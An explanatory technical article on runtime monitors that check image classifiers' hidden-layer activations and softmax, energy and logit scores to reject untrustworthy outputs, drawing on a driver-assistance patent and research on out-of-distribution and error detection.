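# Checking a neural network's hidden layers at run time to judge whether its output can be trusted

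## What a layer check is and what it is meant to catch

A layer check tests a neural network's answer while the network is in use. It compares values that the network computed on the way to the answer with a reference that engineers prepared beforehand, then accepts or rejects the answer based on the comparison. Such checks are needed because a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, normally cannot decline to answer. A classifier trained on the ten digits will return a digit even when the input is a photograph of a shoe. In a driver-assistance system, the same weakness can make a car brake for another car that is not there. Most of the published evidence comes from image classifiers and vehicle perception, but researchers now also apply the method to language models.

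### From an image to a class

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that on, so a network with three layers g₁, g₂ and g₃ turns an input x into g₃(g₂(g₁(x))). Each number in a layer's new list comes from one neuron, which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers match the known answers for a large set of examples. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers because an ordinary user never sees their values.

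Most hidden layers also apply a simple nonlinear function. Image networks usually use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a value v with max(0, v), so negative values become zero and positive values stay the same. A neuron followed by ReLU therefore behaves a little like a switch that is off when its output is zero and on when its output is positive.

Image networks typically begin with convolution layers. A convolution filter is a small grid of weights, commonly 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7, that slides across the image and performs the same multiply-and-add at each position. For example, a 3-by-3 filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. It gives 3 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and 0 over an evenly grey patch. Over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right, it gives −3, which ReLU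 turns into 0. The filter therefore responds to only one kind of edge. Its activations across the image form a two-dimensional grid, the activation map, which shows where that edge occurs. A layer with forty filters produces forty maps. Each filter in the next layer takes all of those maps as input, so it can respond to combinations of the simpler features, as Quinton and Chin explain in their lecture slides.

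*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) uses a small network that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network begins with two convolution layers, with 40 and 20 filters, each followed by a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. Four fully connected layers follow, with 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons, and each neuron in them receives every value from the layer before. The output layer has ten neurons, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit with the highest output score. It misclassifies 1.19% of images not used in training.

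Raw output scores can be any size. Engineers usually convert them with the softmax function, which replaces each score v with eᵛ divided by the sum of eᵛ over all classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for car, van and scooter become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67 for car, is the final confidence. A final-confidence check uses only the output layer's scores and typically rejects any answer whose confidence falls below a set limit. The check takes almost no extra computation, but a network can return a high final confidence for an image unlike anything in its training.

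### Where the monitor sits

In a layer check, engineers choose one or more hidden layers to watch and add a monitor, a separate component that uses those layers to accept or reject the network's output while the system runs. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) survey monitors for vehicles and robots and sort them by whether they observe the input, the internal layers or the output. They cover only monitors that sit outside the network and leave it unmodified, which avoids retraining and, they argue, preserves any certification the network already has.

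The network processes an image layer by layer, as it would without a monitor. Once the watched layer has been computed, the monitor copies its activations, so the network doesn't have to run again. The monitor converts the activations to a form it can compare, such as a record of which neurons are on and which are off, and checks the result against a reference. This reference may be a store of patterns from training, a permitted range for each neuron, or a small model trained to tell good cases from bad. If the mismatch exceeds a limit, the monitor rejects the network's answer, and the surrounding system does something else instead of acting on it.

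Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a scooter that a network classifies as a car. Their monitor stores the on-off patterns that appeared in a layer close to the output when the network correctly classified training images of cars. The scooter's pattern is not among them, so the monitor warns that the answer "car" has no support in training, however high the final confidence is.

The reason to check hidden layers is that the output layer discards much of the information in them. The digit network reduces forty activations to ten scores and then to a single confidence value. Two images can produce quite different activations but the same confidence, and only the hidden layers retain the difference. A layer check can use this extra information, but the information may not separate good answers from bad ones. The check also requires access to the network's internals, which a company that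 buys a sealed perception system may not have.

### An early statement of the scheme

*Testing a neural network* (Scharfenberger and Karg, 2023), a patent aimed at driver-assistance cameras (US 11,565,721), gives one of the plainest descriptions of the whole arrangement. It was granted on 31 January 2023 but began as a German application in October 2017, followed by an international filing on 4 October 2018 and publication on 11 April 2019. The owner is Conti Temic microelectronic GmbH, according to Trea's *Christian Scharfenberger*, an online list of the inventor's patents. Continental, the German automotive supplier, counts Temic among the acquisitions that shaped its automotive business, which has traded separately as Aumovio since September 2025. The patent cites an earlier paper on reading hidden layers, published in December 2016 by Xin Li and colleagues, which detects manipulated images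 from the statistics of convolution filters.

The monitor in this scheme is a "plausibility tester", independent of the network it checks. It reads a layer's result, preferably all of it, which for a convolution layer means every activation map. It also reads a confidence value for that result and compares it with a threshold. If the comparison indicates a false detection, the tester blocks the detection from reaching the rest of the vehicle.

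The tester needs a layer confidence, a score for how strongly one hidden layer, read on its own, supports a feature or class. The output layer has softmax, but a hidden layer has no ready-made equivalent. Scharfenberger and Karg list the raw activations, or the result of a statistical model, a small graphical model or a small neural network computed on the activations, but they don't choose among these options. The score may cover a single filter, a group of filters or a whole layer. An engineer building the scheme from the patent would first have to decide how to compute the score, and the patent gives little guidance.

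Example thresholds include 90%, 95% and 99%, and each layer or filter can have its own. Another limit can apply to sudden jumps in confidence from one camera frame to the next. Unusually, the inventors treat very high confidence as suspicious, as well as very low confidence, because they expect real camera images to be noisy.

A tester can be placed behind the last layer, inside individual layers, or above the whole network, where a "validation layer" combines the verdicts from several places. The simplest rules reject the output if any layer looks suspicious (OR) or only if all of them do (AND). The validation layer can also give more weight to layers that have more bearing on the answer. For example, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rejection at 0.5, a suspicious verdict from the heaviest layer would be enough to reject the output, but suspicious verdicts from the other two together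 would not.

Scharfenberger and Karg also describe a version with a second check, which runs only when the first has found something odd. It may be a small classifier of a different type that examines the same image independently, or a comparison with a list of the network's known false detections. The tester blocks the output only if the second check confirms the suspicion. This should reduce false alarms, but a wrong output will get through if either check misses it.

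The independent claim, which defines the patent's legal reach, is much broader than this description. It requires only one result and one confidence value from one layer, a threshold, and the blocking of any result the tester judges false. A dependent claim covers checking only the last layer, which amounts to a final-confidence check. Scharfenberger and Karg report no test results, dataset or error rate, and they leave the thresholds to be set by experience and experiment. The benefits they list, such as fewer false detections and computing time saved by stopping the network early, are expectations that others would have to test.

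### Two meanings of plausible

In the patent, a result is plausible if its values fall within expected limits. *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023), the plan of a doctoral project at the Technical University of Munich and Continental, defines plausibility as the degree to which a network's outputs agree with "established domain knowledge or expected behavior". Checking outputs against domain knowledge is rather different from checking them against expected behavior.

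In most layer checks, expected behaviour means that the network is responding as it did to its training data. Domain knowledge means facts about the world, such as that cars do not hover above the road, or that a solid obstacle visible in the camera image should also return an echo to the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

A check against training behaviour can disagree with a check against physics or other sensors. If a camera picks up a life-size photograph of a car on the back of a lorry, the hidden layers may respond much as they would to a real car, because the picture shows an ordinary car. A check against training behaviour would then accept the detection, while a comparison with the lidar, which finds a flat panel, would reject it. The reverse can happen with an overturned lorry lying across two lanes. It is consistent with physics and the other sensors, but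 few training images show one, so the activations may well look strange. Layer checks mostly test agreement with training, but readers can easily take "verifies plausibility" to mean that a monitor checks the output against the world.

Some designs combine the two. Keser is interested in concept bottleneck models, which translate their internal values into concepts a person can name before they produce an answer. If those concepts include wheels and a windscreen, a rule can require both before the system accepts the answer "car". Keser concedes that this depends on good-quality interpretable features, and that translating internal values into concepts can lose detail.

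Keser also identifies a gap that concerns any monitor of object detectors. A verifier that runs only when the network reports an object can catch false detections, but it has nothing to examine when the network misses a pedestrian. A layer check can avoid this limitation because the hidden layers produce activations for every frame, even when the network reports no object. Schotschneider and colleagues include one monitor, by Yatbaz and colleagues, that looks for missed objects in the activations of lidar-based detectors. A missed object leaves no output to block, so the vehicle would need some other response.

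### Four things a check might catch

The same monitor can serve several purposes, but not equally well. The purpose that has drawn the most attention is detecting inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. These include new classes of object, unusual viewpoints and changed textures. The scooter is an example if the training images contained nothing like it.

Familiar-input errors are wrong answers on inputs that resemble the training data. For example, the digit network may classify a carelessly written 4 as a 9, even though the handwriting is of the same kind as in its training images. Schotschneider and colleagues attribute such errors to insufficient network capacity, training sets with too little variety, and overfitting, in which a network learns noise in its training data. There is less reason to expect a layer check to catch these errors, because the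 hidden layers may respond to a 4 that looks like a 9 just as they do to a genuine 9.

A manipulated input is an image or scene that somebody has altered to provoke a wrong answer. The alteration may be faint noise across the whole picture or a conspicuous printed patch, such as a sticker that makes a classifier misread a traffic sign. Such manipulation was the inventors' main worry in the patent. Unlike in the other cases, an attacker may know about the monitor and try to deceive it too.

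A flipped bit in the processor's memory can give an activation a wildly wrong value while the calculation continues without an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. A monitor that examines only the input image can't detect such hardware faults because they don't change the image, but the hidden layers may show the disturbance directly. Geissler and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, summarise the activations of convolution layers by their quantiles and use decision trees to recognise the deviations these faults cause.

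Research effort is uneven across the four problems. Of the sixteen monitors that Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate in their survey, ten address unfamiliar inputs in some form, four address manipulated inputs and one addresses hardware faults. The survey also rates monitoring internal layers above monitoring inputs or outputs for detecting unfamiliar inputs, attacks and errors on familiar inputs. These ratings match methods to problems and do not come from a common test, so they give little indication of how much better a layer check performs.

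The survey's labels can also be misleading. It lists the monitor of Cheng and colleagues as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs, but the results they report for handwritten digits and traffic signs show how many ordinary validation images the network got wrong and how many of those the monitor flagged.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Scoring a monitor requires first deciding which outputs it should reject. A monitor meant to catch unfamiliar inputs should reject every unfamiliar image, even those the network classifies correctly, while one meant to catch errors should reject only wrong answers. The digit experiment scores the monitor on catching errors. For each image, the monitor finds the closest recorded pattern for the class the network chose and counts the neurons that differ from it, treating a higher count as more suspicious. The percentages that Cheng and colleagues report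 convert to the following counts per 10,000 images.

| Neurons that differ from the closest recorded pattern | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 9,197 |
| 1 | 38 | 527 |
| 2 | 25 | 116 |
| 3 or more | 19 | 41 |
| All images | 119 | 9,881 |

If the alarm sounds at three or more, it sounds 60 times, and the answer is wrong in 19 of those cases. The detection rate, the share of outputs deserving rejection that the monitor rejects, is 19 out of 119, or 16%. The false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it rejects, is 41 out of 9,881, or 0.4%. Precision, the share of alarms that are justified, is 19 out of 60, or 32%.

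Cheng and colleagues rightly emphasise that the monitor rarely raises an alarm at this setting and that its alarms deserve attention. But it misses 100 of the 119 errors. Raising an alarm when one or more neurons differ would catch 82 of them (69%), but would also reject 684 correct answers, reducing precision to 11%.

Precision depends on how common errors are, so a figure measured in one setting may not hold in another. If errors became ten times as frequent while the detection rate stayed at 16% and the false-alarm rate at 0.4%, precision would rise from 32% to about 84%. Cheng and colleagues therefore give their own figure on the condition that the images in use resemble those in the validation set.

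The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes a monitor's performance without requiring a choice of alarm setting. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible setting. The area under it is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The counts above give a respectable AUROC of roughly 0.82, yet the same monitor misses five errors in six at its quietest setting. AUROC on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will perform once somebody has chosen an alarm setting.

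## Checking only the final confidence score

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed rejecting an answer when its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. The test needs no extra training and almost no extra computation, so any check of the hidden layers has to outperform it. Ten years later, it is still the usual baseline for methods that predict a classifier's errors.

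### The highest softmax probability

Suppose a network has K classes and gives them the raw output scores z₁ to z_K, which researchers call logits. With exp(v) standing for eᵛ, the softmax probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The monitor accepts the answer if the largest of these probabilities reaches the threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this on three standard image collections: the MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs of a hundred kinds).

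| Images | Wrong answers | Mean confidence of wrong answers | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |

An average confidence of 80% on wrong answers is misleading, but the confidence score still helps separate right answers from wrong ones, because right answers usually score higher. Cheng and colleagues' on-off pattern monitor reached an AUROC of roughly 0.82 on digits. This doesn't give layer checks an obvious advantage over the confidence score, though the two were tested on different networks.

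The check also detects many unfamiliar inputs. It separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, but it did worse when the unfamiliar inputs were closer to the training data. For a network that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 against tweets and only 0.61 against weblogs, which are more like newspaper prose.

### What softmax leaves out

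A network with three classes might give an image raw scores of 4, 1 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, so the top probability is 54.6 / 59.0, or about 0.93. Doubling every weight and bias in the last layer would double the scores to 8, 2 and 1. This would raise the top probability to about 0.997 for the same image, without changing which class the network picks for any image.

Softmax probabilities also depend only on the gaps between scores, not on their overall level. Subtracting 3 from scores of 4, 1 and 0.5 gives 1, −2 and −2.5, and the top probability is still 0.93. Yet an image with a top score of 1 may show much less of what the network associates with the class than an image with a top score of 4.

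Two other scores keep this level. The maximum logit is simply the largest zₖ. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed for this purpose, combines all the raw scores:

E = −log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so monitors usually use −E to make a high value mean "familiar" for all three scores. They reject an input when −E falls below a threshold.

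| Raw scores | Highest softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0.5 | 0.93 | 4 | 4.08 |
| 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 1, −2, −2.5 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.08 |

The logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. Both terms tend to be high for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a monitor could use. Liu and colleagues show this with a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number, which the network had not trained on. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

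With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax check accepted 51% of unfamiliar images across six collections, and the energy check accepted 33%. Their average AUROCs were close, at 0.909 for softmax and 0.919 for energy, and softmax had the higher AUROC on two of the six collections. Energy's advantage therefore depends a good deal on where the engineer sets the threshold.

The maximum logit helps most when a network has many similar classes. Suppose a network with a thousand classes gives two breeds of dog a score of 10 each and everything else 0. The top probability is then about 0.49, although the evidence for a dog is strong. A softmax check may reject this familiar image, while the maximum logit is still 10. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores as ways to detect unfamiliar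 images. Using the maximum logit raised mean AUROC from 0.852 to 0.872 for a network trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and from 0.760 to 0.858 for one trained on 365 kinds of place. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the gain was 0.001.

Recent papers disagree on which score is best. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) favours a form of softmax over the maximum logit because the largest score alone ignores the other classes' scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) call the maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method, but they too improved their results by adding some of the other high scores. All of these scores take little computation, so an engineer can try each of them before building anything more elaborate. None of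 them corrects the inflation in the second row of the table, where doubling the raw scores made the answer look better supported by every measure.

### High confidence without a good basis

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, so a digit classifier shown a shoe cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The most uncertain output it can give is 0.1 for each digit. Ordinary training does not teach it to produce this output, because every training image belongs to one of the ten classes and training pushes the probability of that class towards 1.

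Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, illustrate the result with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. They trained a network on three classes, then gave it 1,000 images from each of those classes and from a fourth. The network's three output probabilities add up to 1, so each output can be drawn as a point in a triangle. At a corner, one class has all the probability; along an edge, one class has none; and at the centre, all three are equal. Outputs for both the known and unknown classes gathered at the corners and along the edges. Very few images from the unknown class landed near the centre, where a low confidence threshold would have caught them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, but the check still performed poorly when the network knew only a few classes.

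Confidence can even increase as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, every output score changes at a constant rate as the input changes. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own fixed rates.

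If all the values of an input are multiplied by a growing number α, the input switches regions a finite number of times and then stays in the last one. From then on, the class whose score has the highest rate pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the top probability approaches 1. With two classes and a lead of 0.1 times α, confidence is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

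The result holds under these conditions:

- The network uses ReLU or a close variant, with fully connected, convolution or residual layers and max or average pooling.
- No two classes have identical rates in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain for a normally trained network.
- The direction is not one of the rare ones in which two classes tie for the highest rate.
- The input can grow without limit.

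Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. They tested the effect by scaling up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor required was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they brought the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the digit classifier was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of them, and the CIFAR-10 classifier on 99.9%.

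Confidence was more reliable on ordinary unfamiliar photographs. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on house numbers, and confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85. A threshold can therefore still catch many unfamiliar inputs, but the theorem rules out any guarantee that confidence will fall as inputs become stranger. Dividing the raw scores by a constant does not help, because the gap between the leading class and the others still grows. The maximum logit and the energy score do not help either if the leading class's raw score is rising, because both then make the input look more familiar.

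Retraining can reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on deliberately altered noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut mean confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100 with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, the same network's mean confidence was still 0.764. Retraining also changes the network, and the main convenience of an external monitor is that it doesn't.

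### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are correct. It ranks well if wrong answers get lower scores than correct ones. A score can have either property without the other. A network that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't separate wrong answers from correct ones. Another network that gives every correct answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 is badly overconfident about its errors, but a threshold of 0.985 catches all of them.

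A monitor that accepts or rejects outputs needs a score that ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of two models that answer questions about images, reports calibration error but uses AUROC, which measures this ranking, as its main metric. It does so because AUROC shows whether the score is useful for deciding which answers to pass to someone else. Calibration matters when people read the score as a probability, for example when they set the threshold at 95% because they can tolerate one error in twenty. If the score is poorly calibrated, they have to find the threshold by measuring errors on labelled examples.

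Improving calibration usually does little to improve how a monitor ranks answers. The common method, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled examples. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that temperature scaling improves calibration but rarely changes the order in which a monitor would accept answers.

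Temperature scaling can occasionally change how answers rank by confidence, but only when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has a single serious rival class, 2 points behind the top score, and another has nine rivals, all 4 points behind. Doubling all the scores raises the first image's top probability from 0.88 to 0.982 and the second's from 0.86 to 0.997, so the second now ranks higher. Such swaps don't necessarily favour correct answers, and Rabanser and Papernot conclude that real improvement requires a score that can reorder answers, for instance by using richer features from inside the network.

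The room for improvement is the gap between a real monitor and an ideal one, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. If a network is 92% accurate, the ideal monitor could accept 92% of inputs without letting through an error. A real monitor falls short partly because some wrong answers get high confidence scores and some correct answers get low ones. Other causes also contribute, such as images too ambiguous for any score to show whether the answer is correct.

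### How well current classifiers rank their errors

In extensive evaluations, no other score based on the raw outputs has consistently beaten the highest softmax probability at finding errors on familiar inputs, according to *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026). On unfamiliar inputs, however, the maximum logit and energy often help.

Other scores computed from a network's output can carry nearly the same information as its confidence score. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tests a ten-class image classifier with the highest softmax probability and with entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The two scores rank the test images in almost exactly the same order, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000. Most of the network's errors were confusions between animals, especially cats and dogs, and changing the formula applied to the output adds hardly any information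 about these errors.

The ranking of output scores also seems fairly stable when image quality drops. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) tests how well softmax probability, entropy, energy and the gap between the top two raw scores detect errors by ResNet-50, a widely used image network. It uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each corrupted in fifteen ways at three strengths (45,000 cases). On the images held back for confirmation, no suspected reversal in the ranking of two scores reached 0.01 AUROC.

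Shin and Kim also give a geometric reason to look further inside the network. The last hidden layer of ViT-B/16, a common image network, produces 768 activations, which can be treated as a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Near any given point, the top probability responds to small movements in only one direction and stays almost unchanged for small movements in the other 767. The monitor loses information about those other directions when it reduces the thousand raw scores to one number, since the raw scores can retain everything in the 768 activations.

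This argument is weaker than the figure of 767 makes it seem, because any single score, including one computed from hidden layers, has the same property. The ignored directions matter only if movement along them is related to errors, which Shin and Kim treat as an empirical question. In their tests, adding a hidden-layer signal helped less as the softmax check improved.

### "Too good to be plausible"

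All the checks so far treat low confidence as the warning sign. *Testing a neural network*, a patent, also treats confidence above, for example, 90% as a sign of manipulation, and calls such a detection "too good to be plausible", because noise, dirt, fog and darkness should keep confidence on real camera images below that level.

Published figures contradict this for networks that are usually right. On 1,000 images, the *ShiftGuard* classifier was 92.4% accurate and had a mean top probability of 0.981. Since no probability can exceed 1, a mean that high requires at least about 810 of the images to score above 0.9. An upper limit of 0.9 on the top probability would reject all of these. The network made only 76 errors, so the limit would reject at least 734 of the 924 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 79% or more.

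Real camera images do not support the claim either. Hein and colleagues' classifier for house numbers in street photographs had a mean confidence of 0.980 and an error rate of 3.53%. By the same arithmetic, rejecting answers above 90% confidence would discard at least four-fifths of its answers. Their CIFAR-100 classifier, with a mean confidence of 0.751 and an error rate of 32%, fits the inventors' expectation better, but an upper limit would still tend to remove the answers most likely to be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated low confidence as suspicious and obtained an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting errors on CIFAR-10. Treating high confidence as suspicious instead would give 0.07, far worse than chance.

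The patent's version with a second check would avoid most of these wrongful rejections, because a high score would only trigger that check. But with a network like *ShiftGuard*'s, the second check would run on at least four images in five, so this version would lose most of its intended savings in computing time.

The inventors' argument is stronger for some attacks. Hein and colleagues altered noise images to maximise confidence, and their CIFAR-10 network gave the altered images a mean confidence that rounds to 1.000, compared with 0.949 for genuine images. The ordinary confidence check had an AUROC of 0.035, so high confidence was the warning sign. An upper limit very close to 1 might catch such images. An upper limit of 0.9 would also reject at least 49% of the genuine ones, and probably many more. An attacker who knew either limit could aim for a confidence just below it.

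An upper limit makes more sense for a single filter's response, which the patent also proposes to check, than for the final confidence score. A softmax probability near 1 is normal for a clear image, but a ReLU activation has no fixed maximum. If a filter never exceeded 12 on the training images and now gives 60, something unusual has happened, perhaps a manipulated image or a flipped bit in memory. The theorem of Hein and colleagues also supports such a limit, because it shows that the gaps between output scores can grow without limit only if some activation in the last hidden layer does too. Softmax turns that growth into a confidence near 1, while the activation may lie far outside the range seen in training. Each filter's limit has to be based on its own past responses, because these are not percentages and a threshold like 90% can't be applied to them.

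## Choosing which layers and which values to read

A large network produces too many activations for a monitor to record and compare them all, so engineers have to choose which layers to watch and how much of each layer to keep. No choice of layers has proved best for every network, so engineers have to compare the options on held-out data, meaning examples not used to train the network or the monitor.

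### What to keep from a layer

One early block of ResNet-50 converts a photograph into 256 activation maps of 56 by 56, or 802,816 values. A simple check compares each value with a lower and an upper bound based on the training images of one class. At 4 bytes per bound, the bounds take about 6.4 MB per class, or 6.4 GB for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

Full maps keep the strength and position of every response, though position isn't always useful. A car on the left of the picture activates different parts of a map from a car on the right, so the bounds will only cover both positions if the training images include both. Separate bounds for each neuron also don't capture correlations between neurons. If two neurons always switch on together in training, the bounds will still accept an image that switches on only one.

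Keeping so many values also increases false alarms. If each value of a familiar image independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling outside its bounds, the average image would have eight values out of bounds, and a monitor that rejects an image for any violation would reject almost every one. With 256 values and the same chance, it would reject about one in 400.

Averaging each map leaves 256 values, whose bounds take about 2 KB per class. The average keeps the overall strength of a feature but loses where it appears and how concentrated the response is. A map with 3,136 at one position and 0 everywhere else has an average of 1, the same as a map with 1 at every position. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that familiar images are considerably more likely than unfamiliar ones to produce a few very strong activations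 within a map, which averaging hides. Storing each map's maximum as well keeps some of this information and doubles the memory to about 4 KB per class. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for vehicle perception that uses five statistics per map: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles.

On-off patterns don't record how large an activation is. Activations of 0.1 and 60 both count as "on", so the monitor would miss a filter whose response jumps far beyond its usual range. The patterns do record which neurons were on together. The time and memory they need depend on how the monitor stores and searches them. Cheng and colleagues use decision diagrams, a compact way to store sets of on-off patterns that becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of 8 GB of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. On a layer of 40,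 the patterns took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 digits. Bounds on four layers took 2 seconds to check the digits and 8 seconds to build, plus about 159 seconds to group the training activations into clusters beforehand.

Watching only some of the neurons reduces all these requirements. Cheng and colleagues keep the neurons for which a small change in activation most changes the score of the class in question. For a neuron in the layer just before the output, this effect is the size of the weight connecting it to that score. They watched 21 of 84 neurons for the stop-sign class of a traffic-sign network. The monitor gets no information from the other neurons, which may respond to an unfamiliar object or strongly affect the score of another class.

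Engineers who have examples of failures can instead rank neurons by how well each one separates good cases from bad. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of false answers from medical language models, ranks them by AUROC and counts 0.2 as equal to 0.8, because a monitor can reverse the score. Such rankings easily pick up chance patterns. Among 10,000 independent neurons with no relation to errors, the best would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.66 on a sample of 100 good and 100 bad cases.

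The most drastic summary reduces the whole layer to one confidence value. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) compute the energy score from a hidden layer's activations instead of the output scores. This score takes almost no storage, but the largest activations dominate it, and it doesn't show which neurons produced them. In some layers, unfamiliar images had lower energy than familiar ones, the reverse of the usual pattern at the output. An engineer would need examples to find out whether high or low energy is suspicious in each layer.

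For the ResNet-50 block, the options compare as follows. The reference consists of two bounds per value, except for on-off patterns.

| What the monitor reads | Values per image | Reference per class | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full maps | 802,816 | 6.4 MB | Correlation |
| On-off pattern of the full maps | 802,816 bits | 100 KB for each stored pattern | Magnitude |
| Five statistics per map | 1,280 | 10 KB | Position |
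| Average of each map | 256 | 2 KB | Position and spread within the map |
| Averages of a quarter of the maps | 64 | 0.5 KB | Everything in the other maps |
| One energy value | 1 | 8 bytes | Which features responded |

### Correlations and distances in full maps

A covariance matrix would restore the lost correlations, because it records how every pair of values varies together. For the full maps, it would have about 645 billion entries and take 2.6 TB, or half that if the engineer stores each pair only once. Monitors also typically need to invert the matrix to compute the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the class average relative to the usual variation. Inversion is possible only with more training images than values, and ImageNet has at most 1,300 images per class. With 256 averages, the matrix takes about 262 KB and 1,300 images are enough to invert it,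 though not to estimate every entry precisely.

Henzinger and colleagues tried a simpler way to keep correlations, adding bounds on pairs of neurons. This took 121 seconds on one layer. Plain bounds on four layers took 2 seconds, detected more unfamiliar digits and raised fewer false alarms. The plain bounds had the advantage of more layers, but checking those layers was a better use of computing time than bounding pairs.

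Distances also become less informative as the number of values grows. Suppose each image has d values, which are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two familiar images averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). If an unfamiliar image shifts 20 of the values by 3, the squared distance increases by about 180. This is easy to detect with 256 values, where the standard deviation is about 45. With 802,816 values, the standard deviation is about 2,530, so the same increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

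Real activations are strongly correlated, so the problem is less severe than in this example. It is still one reason Henzinger and colleagues give each layer its own monitor instead of combining the values from several layers into one long list.

### The case for late layers

Layers near the output are small, and inputs of the same class tend to produce similar activations there. Henzinger and colleagues explicitly assume this in their method, and also assume that these activations differ between classes. A tight reference can then cover one class's activations and little else.

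Reading only the last hidden layer can miss unfamiliar inputs, because training rewards the network only for separating the classes it knows. A network that separates cars from lorries may keep information about length and height but discard the number of wheels, so a scooter might look like a small car by the last hidden layer.

*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) offers some evidence for this loss. It reports an experiment in which probes, small linear models trained on a layer's activations, learned to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had not trained on. Probe accuracy fell in the later layers, where the activations varied in fewer independent directions. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) describes the earlier layers as an extractor and the later ones as a tunnel that compresses the extractor's results. This probably happens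 because activations from each class gather around a single point. Networks with fewer training classes had longer tunnels.

These experiments measured how well a probe could tell new classes from each other, which is different from rejecting them as unfamiliar. Two new classes, such as scooters and bicycles, could become indistinguishable from each other while both remain far from a known class, such as cars.

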